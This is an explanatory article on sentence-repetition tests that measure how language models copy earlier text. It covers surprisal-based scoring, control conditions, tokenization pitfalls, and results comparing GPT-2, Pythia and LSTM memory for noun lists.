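# Sentence-repetition tests of copying in language models

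## What is a sentence-repetition test, and why would a language model copy?

A sentence-repetition test is an experiment on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. The experimenter places the same sentence, list or passage in the model's input twice and measures how much better the model predicts it the second time. A short input of this kind might run:

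> The retired beekeeper mailed eleven velvet trumpets to Oslo. It rained for most of the afternoon, and the post office closed early. The retired beekeeper mailed eleven velvet trumpets to Oslo.

The beekeeper sentence has a first presentation and a second presentation here, and the sentence about the rain is the intervening text.

The first time the sentence appears, nearly every word is hard to predict, though a few, such as "to", are easy. After "The retired", "teacher" or "general" is far more likely than "beekeeper". Hundreds of verbs could follow "beekeeper", and neither grammar nor general knowledge makes "trumpets" likely after "eleven velvet".

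The first word of the second presentation is no easier to predict, because "The" opens many sentences and nothing yet marks a repeat. But when the input reaches "The retired" again, those two words have appeared together exactly once before, followed by "beekeeper". From here on, a model with access to the earlier text only needs to find where the latest words occurred before and predict whatever followed them. Copying here means raising a word's probability because it followed the same words earlier in the context. In-context retrieval is the broader term for any use of specific information from earlier in the input, by meaning as well as word for word. A model that retained only the general meaning of the first sentence might give "mailed" a higher probability the second time, but it would also raise the probability of "posted" and "shipped".

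### Tokens, surprisal and perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A single noun may take more than one token. For example, "sparrow" may split into "sp" and "arrow" (Armeni, Honey and Linzen, 2022, *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*).

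At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. The usual name for this is next-word prediction, although "next-token" would be more exact. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of one of these factors:

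surprisal(w_t) = −log₂ P(w_t | w₁, …, w_t₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero bits, one with probability 1/2 has one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has ten. Suppose a model gives "trumpets" a probability of 1 in 16,384 on the first presentation and 0.98 on the second. Its surprisal drops from 14 bits to about 0.03. If a word is split into several pieces, its surprisal is the sum of the surprisals of the pieces, because logarithms turn products into sums. People who train models call the same quantity the loss. Repetition tests commonly report the second surprisal as a percentage of the first, called repeat surprisal.

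Perplexity is average surprisal expressed as an effective number of choices. It equals 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a model that averages 5 bits per token has a perplexity of 32, the same as if it were guessing evenly among 32 tokens.

The growing certainty in the beekeeper example has been measured in real models. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, gave models the same list of three nouns twice. In a model with 70 million parameters (numbers set during training), surprisal fell by 62% on the first noun of the repeated list and by 95% on the last. Each matching noun was further evidence that the whole list was being repeated.

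### What a model can look back at

To copy the first presentation, the model must still have access to it when processing the second. For a transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most current language models, the limit is the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. In the GPT-2 experiments of Armeni, Honey and Linzen, both presentations and everything between them had to fit within a window of 1,024 tokens.

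Transformers use attention to draw on tokens within the window. At each position, an attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Some heads respond to position and some to content, and a type called the induction head performs the look-up that the beekeeper sentence requires. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) point out in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* that a transformer can attend to the exact identity of a token hundreds or thousands of positions back, as long as that token is inside the window.

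An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design without this freedom. It is a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, partly overwriting it at each step. The LSTM that Armeni and colleagues tested had hidden states of 1,840 numbers, so what it keeps about the velvet trumpets must fit in the same limited space as what it keeps about the rain and the post office. A repetition test can reveal a difference in memory that average perplexity hides. On ordinary text, this LSTM predicted about as well as a 12-layer transformer trained on the same Wikipedia articles, with a perplexity of 41.8 against the transformer's 40.6.

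The model's parameters don't change between the two presentations in either design, so any improvement comes from the input alone. Researchers call this in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares a narrower and a broader use of the term. In the narrower use, a model picks up a task such as translation from a few examples in its prompt. In the broader use, which the paper adopts, tokens late in a context are easier to predict than tokens early in it. Copying a repeated sentence is one of the plainest cases of the broader kind.

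### Why ordinary training rewards copying

A standard transformer tends to learn to copy during training, though nobody programs it to. Training runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to lower the surprisal of each token that comes next. Any behavior that lowers surprisal often enough will tend to develop, and copying can lower it because text repeats itself a great deal. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus of web pages, have appeared earlier in their 4,000-token context.

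That number makes copying look more useful than it is, because it includes every "the" and every comma. Knowing that "the" has occurred before doesn't help predict whether it comes next. A stricter count includes a token only if it and the token just before it have appeared together, in that order, earlier in the context. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) counted such tokens in a training run of 40 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They found 12.7 billion, or 31.7%.

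Şahin and colleagues describe these as positions that copying could have predicted correctly, which is only loosely true because the context may offer more than one word to copy. Suppose an article mentions New York, then New Jersey, then New York again. The last "York" counts because it completes a pair already in the context, but by then "New" has been followed by both "York" and "Jersey". The count also leaves out cases where copying would fail because the next word is new, such as when "New" appears again but is followed by "Hampshire" for the first time. So 31.7% measures opportunities for copying, not how often a model would succeed by following the rule blindly.

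*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) measures how often a repeated context is followed by the same token in 512-token samples from another training corpus, Dolma. It treats separately a band of tokens that were unusually easy to predict given how rare their contexts were. Outside that band, the preceding token had occurred earlier in the sample at 47% of positions, but the next token matched one of the earlier continuations at only 11.2% of all positions. A one-token match therefore included the right continuation about one time in four, sometimes among several candidates. Two-token matches were rarer, occurring at 11% of positions, but somewhat more reliable, since they included the right continuation at 3.4% of all positions.

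Inside the band, by contrast, the preceding token had occurred before at 74% of positions, and an earlier continuation was correct at 61%. The examples come from population statistics that repeat the same phrasing line after line, from Bible verses, and from names. Once a play has mentioned Troilus, for instance, the token "Tro" is a strong hint that "il" comes next. Copying predicts the next token very well in places like these and poorly in many others, so training rewards a model for copying only when the match is reliable.

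A sentence repeated word for word gives a very long match, but ordinary writing seldom repeats a sentence back to back. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, put consecutive sentence repeats at 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Models evidently apply what they learn from repeated names and stock phrases to whole sentences. When Xu and colleagues fed a transformer a sentence twice in a row, more than 90% of the tokens had a higher probability the second time. They guess that the model has learned a shortcut, which is to take the next word from the earlier sentence when the preceding words match.

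Two further results suggest that models learn to copy during training. In experiments by Armeni, Honey and Linzen, a transformer with random, untrained parameters got no benefit from a repeated list. When Şahin and colleagues left the repeated pairs out of a model's training loss, the model became much worse at repeating random sequences.

### Copying from the context and reciting training data

A model can also predict a passage well because the passage was in its training data. Given "To be, or not to be, that is the", a typical language model will put a high probability on "question" even if the word appears nowhere in its input. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely defines this kind of memorization as unusually high probability on specific sequences from the training data. The standard test for it, used in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), is to supply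 the opening of a training passage and score the original continuation. The prompt need not contain that continuation, which is stored in the model's parameters, whereas a repetition test includes the answer in the input.

The rule behind copying does not depend on which words are involved. Olsson and colleagues describe it as induction "over the context, rather than over the training data". Such a rule can copy a sentence nobody has written before, while recitation works only on text the model has stored. The two can conflict during training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), models that overfitted to repeated training data also became worse at copying text from their context.

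In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) intervened on a trained model's internal activity while it answered questions. They could switch it between copying a token from the prompt and using stored knowledge, though inducing copying was easier.

Low surprisal doesn't show whether the model copied a sentence from the prompt or recalled it from training. Comparing surprisal on the first and later presentations helps, since a memorized sentence is already easy to predict the first time and leaves little room for improvement. Relying on this comparison alone is risky, though, because the surrounding text also affects recitation. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* reports that adding retrieved documents to a prompt suppressed some borderline recitations and produced others that the opening alone had not. Experimenters therefore prefer material the model is unlikely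 to have seen in training, such as velvet trumpets, arbitrary nouns and random tokens.

### Three kinds of test material

Natural sentences and passages are closest to what models and people ordinarily read. Xu and colleagues took sentences from books and Wikipedia. Vaidya and colleagues used spans of 40 to 100 words from transcripts of spoken stories and presented each one two to four times in a row. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times*, gave models paragraphs from the *Guardian* twice, and surprisal dropped nearly to zero on the second presentation. With natural text, researchers can measure how strongly copying affects the prediction of real prose and compare models directly with human readers. However, grammar and topic already make many of the words predictable, so those words have little surprisal for copying to remove. Unusual sentences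 reduce this problem while keeping normal syntax.

Lists of nouns isolate memory for particular words and their order, because grammar doesn't make "vapor" more likely than any other noun after "county, muscle". Armeni, Honey and Linzen put such lists in a short story in which Mary writes down some words before a meeting, takes a break for coffee, and afterwards reads the list again. They built 23 lists of ten nouns and rotated each through ten starting points, which made 230 lists and tested every noun in every position. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time: the number of nouns, the length of the intervening text (from 26 to 435 tokens), or whether the nouns are arbitrary or all of one kind, such as "robin, sparrow, heron". The phrase "she read the list again" is a cue that the list will repeat, whereas the beekeeper example repeats without a cue. A model that scores well on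 the lists can therefore retrieve words when cued, but it might be worse at noticing an unannounced repetition.

Random tokens remove grammar, topic and meaning. If an experimenter draws each token uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, no model can average a loss below log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits per token, on the first presentation. On the second, a perfect copier could reduce that almost to zero. Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences to define induction heads because, in ordinary text, a head might seem to copy when it is only favoring earlier tokens that fit the context. In a random sequence, no token fits better than another. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also uses random material to avoid interference from normal token statistics, and likens it to human free-recall experiments, in which people see a series of random words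 and then report the ones they remember.

The drawback of random tokens is that they look like almost nothing in the training data. Repeating them correctly is good evidence that a model has a general ability to match and copy, but doesn't show how much the model uses that ability on prose, so it helps to test both. Şahin and colleagues gave their models 1,000 repeated sequences of random tokens and 1,000 of Wikipedia text in the same layout, so that any gap between the two scores would come from the material.

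## How is the change in prediction measured, and what must be ruled out?

A repetition test gives two surprisals for each word, one from each presentation. Experimenters can combine these into a score in several ways, which can give very different results on the same data. Surprisal can also fall for reasons other than copying, so the test needs control conditions in which the second text is new or reordered.

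### Turning surprisals into a score

Suppose a model processes "Walruses repainted most of Belgium" twice. The table gives invented surprisals for every word but the first.

| Word | First presentation (bits) | Second presentation (bits) | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| repainted | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| most | 9 | 0.5 | 6% |
| of | 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% |
| Belgium | 12 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Mean | 8.125 | 0.575 | 24% |

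Let s₁(i) and s₂(i) be the surprisals of word i on the first and second presentations, and n the number of words scored. Armeni, Honey and Linzen define repeat surprisal as the ratio of the two means:

repeat surprisal = 100 × [(1/n) Σ s₂(i)] / [(1/n) Σ s₁(i)]

For the walrus sentence this is 0.575 / 8.125, or about 7%. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak instead compute a ratio for each word and then average the ratios:

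mean ratio = 100 × (1/n) Σ [s₂(i) / s₁(i)]

This comes to about 24%. Repeat loss change is 100% minus this figure, so a higher number means better retrieval. The walrus sentence would score about 76%.

The gap between 7% and 24% comes almost entirely from "of". Grammar already made "of" likely in the first presentation, so the second could hardly lower its surprisal. In the mean ratio, "of" has a weight of one quarter, like every other word. The ratio of means weights each word by its first surprisal, which gives "of" a weight of only 0.5 / 32.5, or 1.5%. Without "of", both measures come to about 6%. A very predictable word can distort the mean ratio even more. If the surprisal of "of" had risen from 0.05 bits to 0.15, a fall in probability from 97% to 90%, the mean ratio would be 79%, while the ratio of means would still be 6%.

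Arbitrary nouns are seldom so predictable at first, so the mean ratio is safer for noun lists than for prose. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak also combine their 230 list scores with a 20% trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest fifths before averaging. Trimming removes the influence of a few odd lists, but it wouldn't help with a predictable word that occurs in every list.

Neither ratio shows the starting level. If a strong model's surprisal falls from 6 bits to 0.6 and a weak model's falls from 12 bits to 0.6, they predict the second presentation equally well. But the weak model gets the better repeat surprisal, 5% against 10%, because it did worse the first time.

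Subtraction avoids dividing by small numbers. If P₁(i) and P₂(i) are the word's probabilities on the two presentations, the average difference in log-probability is:

difference = (1/n) Σ [s₁(i) − s₂(i)] = (1/n) Σ log₂ [P₂(i) / P₁(i)]

The walrus sentence gains 7.55 bits per word, which corresponds to multiplying each word's probability by about 187. The drawback of measuring the change in bits is that rare words can gain more. A noun that goes from 14 bits to 4 gains 10 bits, but the model still gives it only a 1-in-16 chance. A noun that goes from 5 bits to 0.1 gains less than half as much, although its probability is now 93%.

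Top-1 accuracy ignores the size of the probabilities and counts how often the model's most probable token is the right one:

accuracy = number of correct top predictions / number of positions scored

Accuracy, the share of words the model ranks first correctly, suits comparisons with people, who can guess the next word much more easily than they can assign probabilities to fifty thousand candidates. But it can miss large changes in probability. If the correct word rises from 1 in 16,384 to 30%, its log probability increases by more than 12 bits, yet accuracy does not change if another word has 40%. Once the correct word ranks first, accuracy is the same whether its probability is 51% or 99.9%.

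For random tokens, researchers often score the second presentation alone. If m random tokens are followed by the same m tokens, the measure is the mean loss on the second half:

second-half loss = −(1/m) Σ ln P(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁), for t from m + 1 to 2m

Loss calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* reports copying loss separately from a score for the attention patterns used for copying, because a model's behavior and internal structure may not change by the same amount.

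The loss on the first half must be measured too, because it can't be assumed to equal that of a uniform guess. Uniform guessing gives the lowest possible average loss on random tokens, but a model can do much worse. Godey and Artzi gave a standard transformer with 1.7 billion parameters 1,024 random tokens and then the same tokens again. Its second-half loss was 13.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for a uniform guess. The model clearly copied badly, but it may still have copied to some extent. A language model trained on ordinary text spreads its probability unevenly over the vocabulary, so its loss on random tokens is above 10.8 the first time too. If its first-half loss were 16 nats, for example, 13.8 would be an improvement.

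### Why the first word is often left out

As in the beekeeper example, nothing before the first word of a repeated passage shows that a repeat is coming, unless the experimenter also repeats the lead-in. If "Walruses" had a surprisal of 15 bits the first time and 13 the second, including it would raise the sentence's surprisal on the repeat from 7% to 32% of its first-time value.

Armeni, Honey and Linzen therefore average over only the nouns after the first. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak include the first noun, which makes up a third of their three-noun lists, but also report each position separately. Leaving out the first noun gives a cleaner measure of copying once a match exists, but it also discards the best evidence on whether the model predicted a repetition before any of it appeared.

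Including one unpredictable token in the average hardly matters in long random sequences. A token with a loss of 15.6 bits adds about 0.6 bits to the average over 25 tokens, the length that Olsson and colleagues used to score attention heads, and less than 0.02 bits over 1,024.

Tokenization is another reason to distrust the first word. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, treats a word with a space before it as different from the same word without one, so "Walruses" at the start of an input doesn't match " Walruses" in the middle. A short preface before the first presentation solves this. Random tokens don't have this problem, though the experimenter may still want something before the first token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* puts a single end-of-sequence token in front of the two copies.

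### More context of any kind

The second presentation always comes later in the input than the first, and later text tends to be easier to predict. By the time Mary reads her list again, the model has already processed one comma-separated list of nouns, and familiarity with that format alone might help it predict any second list better.

The control replaces the repeated list with a new one and keeps everything else the same. Armeni, Honey and Linzen took the new nouns from one of their other 22 lists. In GPT-2, surprisal on these nouns was 96% of its level on the first list. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak ran the same check on Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. The loss generally changed by less than 10%. Extra context therefore can't explain most of the much larger drop on repeated lists.

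A new list isn't a perfectly neutral comparison, though, because it comes right after a statement that Mary is reading the same list. A model that copies will assign most of the probability to the old nouns. If it gives the expected noun 98%, all other words share the remaining 2%, which can add about 5.6 bits to the surprisal of the noun that actually comes. This penalty could hide a real benefit from the extra context. The penalty should shrink once a noun or two has failed to match, so it helps to plot surprisal word by word as well as average it.

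Lists with a theme need a more careful control. For these, Armeni, Honey and Linzen drew the new nouns from a different category, so "hammer, saw, nails" might replace "robin, sparrow, heron". If the repeated birds are easier to predict than the new tools, the model may have retained the particular birds, or only that the list was about birds. A second list of different birds would distinguish between these explanations.

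### The right words in any order

A model might also retain which nouns were on the list but not their order. To check for this, the experimenter shuffles the second list. The model should do better on an identical list than on a shuffled one if it has retained the order, and equally well on both if it has retained only the set of words.

Even perfect memory for the words leaves some surprisal on a shuffled list. Suppose a model has retained all ten nouns, knows nothing about their order, and rules out each noun once it has appeared. After the first noun, nine candidates remain. Each has a probability of 1/9, so the next noun costs log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The one after that costs log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and so on down to the last noun, which is certain and costs nothing. The mean over the nine non-initial nouns is:

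(log₂ 9 + log₂ 8 + … + log₂ 1) / 9 = log₂(9!) / 9 = 18.47 / 9 ≈ 2.05 bits

No model can average below 2.05 bits per noun when the order is random, but many models will do worse. A model that doesn't rule out the nouns already used has ten candidates at every step and a surprisal of 3.32 bits each time. A model that remembers the original order well may do even worse. Suppose it gives 90% probability to the noun that came next in the original list and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining eight. If one of those eight comes next, its surprisal is 6.3 bits, twice what it would have been if the model knew nothing about the order.

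A high score on shuffled lists is therefore ambiguous, since it can come from a poor memory for the words or a strong memory for their order. The score on identical lists distinguishes the two. The 2.05-bit benchmark is also useful for identical lists, because a model with no information about the order of arbitrary nouns can't average less than that. A clearly lower surprisal means that the model used the order.

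The floor also rises with list length, from 0.5 bits for three nouns to 1.15 for five and 1.58 for seven. Armeni, Honey and Linzen note that surprisal on shuffled lists should therefore grow with list length even if the model's memory is perfect. Dividing the floor by the mean surprisal on the first list makes it comparable to a repeat surprisal. If ten arbitrary nouns averaged 15 bits the first time, the best possible score on a shuffled list would be about 14%.

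### Memorized text and cue phrases

When a model has memorized a passage in training, repeat surprisal moves toward 100%, which makes copying look weaker than it is. Memorization can also make copying look stronger than it is, because the first presentation might prompt the model to recite a stored passage that it couldn't have produced from a few opening words. Testing with arbitrary material guards against both errors.

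Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak also offer their new-list control as evidence against memorization, but it is weak. If the model had memorized all the lists, it would predict them equally well in either position, and the ratio would stay near 100%, as it did. High surprisal on the first presentation is stronger evidence.

Test material can also become familiar to newer models once it is published. Armeni, Honey and Linzen printed all their noun lists and the full text of Mary's story in a 2022 appendix, so a model trained since then may have seen them. Drawing new lists avoids this problem for the nouns and takes almost no effort.

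The cue phrase "she read the list again" may also affect the result by prompting the model to look back. It can't make "vapor" likely by itself, because it contains none of the nouns, and it appears in the new and shuffled conditions too. Armeni, Honey and Linzen tested the effect of wording by changing Mary to John, replacing the colon with a comma, and scrambling the words that introduced each list. These changes didn't affect GPT-2 but weakened retrieval in a transformer that the researchers had trained on a much smaller body of Wikipedia text.

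These checks show that GPT-2 did not depend on the exact phrasing, but it may still have needed a cue, since even the scrambled version contains the word "again". The same researchers came closer to removing the cue in a variant they used to test their LSTM, in which Mary writes down two lists, introduced by "One was:" and "And the other:". If anything, this wording suggests that the second list will be different.

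### Words split into several tokens

Adding up the surprisals of a word's pieces gives a slightly wrong surprisal for the word in many widely used models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Pimentel and Meister (2024) showed this in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, as did Oh and Schuler (2024) in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*.

The cause is that these models attach the space between words to the front of the next token, so nothing in a word's own tokens marks where it ends. Oh and Schuler give the example "I was a mat in France". The probability of the token " mat" covers both the word "mat" and the word "matron", which GPT-2 splits into " mat" and "ron", so "mat" can never come out less probable than "matron", whatever the sentence. Some of the surprisal that belongs to "mat" ends up on the next word, because "ron" is much more likely than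 " in" to follow " mat" here. Word probabilities can also add up to more than 1. If a model were certain that " mat" came next and that "ron" followed it, "mat" and "matron" would each have a probability of 1.

Both papers propose the same correction:

P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × B(after the word) / B(before the word)

Here B is the total probability that the model gives, at that point, to tokens that begin a new word. Suppose that on the first presentation " mat" has a surprisal of 10 bits, and B is 1 just before it and 1/4 just after it. The correction raises the surprisal of "mat" to 12 bits and lowers the next word's by 2. On the second presentation, a model that copies gives a B close to 1 after "mat", so the correction almost vanishes. The uncorrected figures would therefore understate how much the prediction of "mat" improved.

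These errors nearly cancel over a whole sentence, because the surprisal missing from one word is added to the next. They affect noun lists more, because the averages include the nouns but not the commas between them, and any surprisal that shifts to a comma is left out of the score. A correction for such lists has to count the comma as the end of a word.

Correcting the probabilities often has a modest effect. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier linguistic analyses with corrected probabilities, the measured quantities changed significantly but the conclusions held. Gruteke Klein and colleagues got very similar results when they used the corrected method in their reading study.

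Tokenizers also complicate comparisons between models. For instance, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* mention that the tokenizer of Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, produces more tokens for the same text. A passage with 60 bits of total surprisal averages 6 bits per token if a tokenizer splits it into 10 tokens, but 4 if it splits it into 15. The number of tokens cancels out of the ratio of means, but it affects per-token loss, accuracy and the mean ratio. Scoring whole words avoids most of the problem.

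### When surprisal is already near zero

A score stops being informative when almost no surprisal remains. If one model gives every repeated word a probability of 98% and another gives 99.8%, their surprisals are about 0.03 and 0.003 bits. If both started at 14 bits, these are 0.2% and 0.02% of the starting value, so both models look perfect, although the first leaves ten times as much probability on wrong words.

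This floor effect can make memory look more robust than it is. GPT-2's repeat surprisal on identical lists hardly changed as the lists grew from three nouns to ten, where it was around 2%. Perhaps the model remembers ten nouns as well as three, or perhaps the test was too easy to show a difference. A longer delay, or distracting text that closely resembles the original, would make the test harder and allow the score to vary more.

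Near-zero surprisals also vary too little between words to be useful for predicting other things. Gruteke Klein and colleagues tried to predict how long people look at each word from its surprisal, but after a model had processed the paragraph once, surprisal had almost no predictive power.

### Getting the probabilities

All of these measures except accuracy require the model's probability for words that the experimenter chose, which many commercial models don't provide. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the parameters that request log-probabilities because the GPT-6.2 models don't support them. Anthropic's guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, lists the log-probability field as "Always empty". Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*).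 Developers have since reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro does not return them, in the forum threads *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* and *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*

Even Google's feature was poorly suited to repetition tests, which need probabilities for words already in the input. It gave probabilities only for the token the model chose to write and its top alternatives. An experimenter could request one new token at a time and look for the target word among the alternatives. This might work on the second presentation, when the target should be near the top. On the first, a word with a probability of 1 in 16,384 would almost never appear in a list of five, so there would be no first surprisal to compare with the second. Asking the model to write out the passage again and counting its errors works with any chatbot, but the result also depends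 on how well the model follows the instruction.

Researchers therefore rely mostly on models they can run themselves. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used 30 publicly available models from families such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, and Godey and Artzi trained their own.

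## Do models recover the exact words in order, or only the gist?

A drop in surprisal on the second presentation shows that a model kept something from the first, but not how much detail. Verbatim memory preserves the words and their order, while gist memory preserves only what the words were about. When the list "robin, sparrow, heron" is repeated, a model with verbatim memory gives "sparrow" a high probability after the second "robin". A model with only gist memory raises the probability of bird names in general.

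The 2022 experiment by Armeni, Honey and Linzen directly tested whether models recover the exact words in order or only the gist, and later work followed its approach. It used the 230 lists of arbitrary nouns in Mary's story and 230 lists of related nouns. Each list was followed by a second one that was identical, had the same nouns in a different order, or had new nouns.

Verbatim memory should help most when the order stays the same, and it should work as well for arbitrary nouns as for related ones. Gist memory should help in any order, but only when the nouns have something in common, unlike those in "patience, notion, movie".

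### Results for two transformers

The researchers tested GPT-2 and a second 12-layer transformer of the same design, which they trained on the Wikipedia articles in Wikitext-103. The table gives the median repeat surprisal for lists of ten arbitrary nouns, with 26 tokens of text between each list and its repeat.

| Model | Identical list | Permuted list | New list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
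| Wikitext transformer | 88% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-2 fits the verbatim pattern closely. When the nouns were repeated, their surprisal was 2% of what it had been the first time. If they averaged 15 bits at first, that is 0.3 bits, or a probability of about 81% per noun. A shared theme made almost no difference, as the figure for ten related nouns was 3%.

The 58% for permuted lists is better evidence that GPT-2 remembered the order than that it partly forgot the list. Assuming 15 bits as before, 58% is 8.7 bits per noun, well above the 3.3 bits of a model that retained the nouns but not their order, so GPT-2 was evidently still favoring the original order. The mismatches may also have led it to treat the list as a different one and shift probability back to nouns outside the original.

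The Wikitext transformer showed the same ranking of conditions but much weaker effects. If a noun's surprisal falls from 15 bits to 88% of that value, the noun becomes only about 3.5 times as probable. The model was slightly sensitive to order, but the gap between identical and permuted lists was only four percentage points, which is weak evidence of verbatim recall.

### Longer lists and longer delays

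People remember short lists better than long ones, so the researchers varied list length from three to ten nouns. GPT-2's scores on identical lists stayed near the minimum at every length, while the Wikitext transformer did slightly worse as the lists grew.

They then kept the lists at ten nouns and extended Mary's break from 26 tokens to 99, 194 and 435. In the longest version she walks through a park, meets her neighbors Sarah and Ryan, and talks with them about dogs and cats. GPT-2 retrieved the list about as well after this as after the 26-token break, while the Wikitext transformer again did slightly worse.

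Armeni and colleagues conclude that the transformers looked up the relevant words directly. A cruder rule, such as predicting that any noun from the last 20 tokens will recur, would have failed after the longer delays. Still, 435 tokens is less than half of GPT-2's context window. The experiment also varied the length of the delay much more than its difficulty, since nothing in the text about the park resembles a second list that the model could confuse with the first.

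The content of the intervening text mattered little as long as it was well formed. In one variant, the researchers replaced most of the text about Mary's walk with a passage about the sea from a book by R. M. Ballantyne, and retrieval still worked. In another, they shuffled the words within each sentence and the order of the sentences, leaving only the final cue intact. The sentence about Mary's busy day became "It needed busy break she day was a and a." After this text, GPT-2's median surprisal on permuted lists of arbitrary nouns rose by 8%.

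The researchers interpret the rise in surprisal on permuted lists as a loss of order information, and suggest that GPT-2 had been using the coherence of the story as a cue to the order of the nouns. But a model that has lost the order should do better on permuted lists, since it no longer favors the wrong noun. Higher surprisal on these lists could mean a weaker memory for the nouns themselves, or even a stronger expectation of the original order. Worse performance on identical lists would be a clear sign of lost order.

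### Why the LSTM's memory looks like gist

By contrast, with 26 tokens of text between the lists, the LSTM's surprisal on the second list fell by only about 5%, and only when the nouns were related. This drop occurred near the beginning of the second list and was about the same whether or not the nouns were in their original order.

A shorter delay helped a little. When only "And the other:" stood between the lists, surprisal fell by 5% for three arbitrary nouns and by 4% for five. For related nouns, it fell by between 12% for three and 5% for ten. The order of the nouns still made no real difference.

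These results make sense if the LSTM blends the nouns into a single summary. A blend of ten bird names still resembles each one, so it can raise the probability of "heron" without storing "heron" separately. A blend of ten arbitrary nouns resembles none of them very much, and it doesn't record which noun came first. Armeni and colleagues therefore describe the LSTM's memory as a semantic gist that fades quickly.

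The gist explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate memory for particular birds from memory for the category, because the new related lists came from a different category. The small benefit for arbitrary nouns, which shared no category, suggests some weak memory for individual words.

The other gap concerns the researchers' conclusion that the LSTM's memory favors the earliest items. They based this partly on the benefit of repetition disappearing later in the second list, but that could happen even if the LSTM remembered the whole first list equally well. Once it has processed "hammer, saw, nails" in the second list, those words already make more tools likely, so remembering the first list would do little to improve its predictions. Lists that change category halfway through would show whether the LSTM remembers early nouns better.

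Earlier research also found that LSTMs keep some information about word order, at least for nearby words. Armeni and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Khandelwal and colleagues in which LSTMs used about 200 tokens of context but were sensitive to word order only within the last 50. A list of ten nouns followed by 26 more tokens is close to that limit.

### What the retrieval depends on

Three further tests examined where the transformers' ability came from. In one, repeat surprisal stayed at 100% in an untrained transformer, so the ability must be learned.

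The second test damaged the attention of the trained GPT-2. An attention head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token so far, and the match between the query and a key determines how much weight that key's token receives. The researchers randomly rearranged the rows of the matrices that produce the keys and queries in all 12 layers. Repeat surprisal for ten related nouns then rose from 3% to 90%, and the model predicted identical lists no better than permuted ones. Repetition still helped slightly regardless of order, much as it did for the LSTM.

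This shows that GPT-2 needs its learned attention patterns to retrieve the list, but the test can't isolate a copying mechanism, because rearranging every layer also disrupts grammar, topic and everything else that depends on attention. The researchers recommend disabling particular heads instead.

Finally, they trained transformers with one, three, six and twelve layers on Wikitext-103. The one- and three-layer models benefited modestly from a repeated list but were not sensitive to its order. The three-layer model, for example, had a repeat surprisal of 85% on both identical and permuted lists of ten nouns. Sensitivity to order emerged gradually in the six- and twelve-layer models. In the twelve-layer model, keeping the original order lowered repeat surprisal by about 5%.

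The three-layer model's drop of 15% is at least as large as the twelve-layer model's 12% drop on arbitrary nouns, so the larger models seem to have improved more in memory for order than in memory overall. Depth may not be the reason, because the models also differed in other ways. They ranged from 29.7 million to 107.7 million parameters, and from three attention heads per layer to twelve, which took the total number of heads from three to 144. Armeni and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

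### How far the conclusions reach

The paper attributes the large gap between GPT-2 and the Wikitext transformer to the amount of training data. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web documents, and Wikitext-103 is a small fraction of that size. But the web pages also contain different kinds of text, including stories, dialogue, quotations and copied passages, while an encyclopedia seldom describes someone rereading a list. The Wikitext transformer also had a smaller vocabulary, of 28,439 tokens. Training the same model on larger and larger samples from a single source would isolate the effect of the amount of data.

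Later evidence makes it more likely that the amount of training matters a great deal. When Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak repeated the test with three-noun lists on the Pythia models, even the smallest (14 million parameters) reduced its surprisal by around 80%. That model is about an eighth the size of the Wikitext transformer, but it had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

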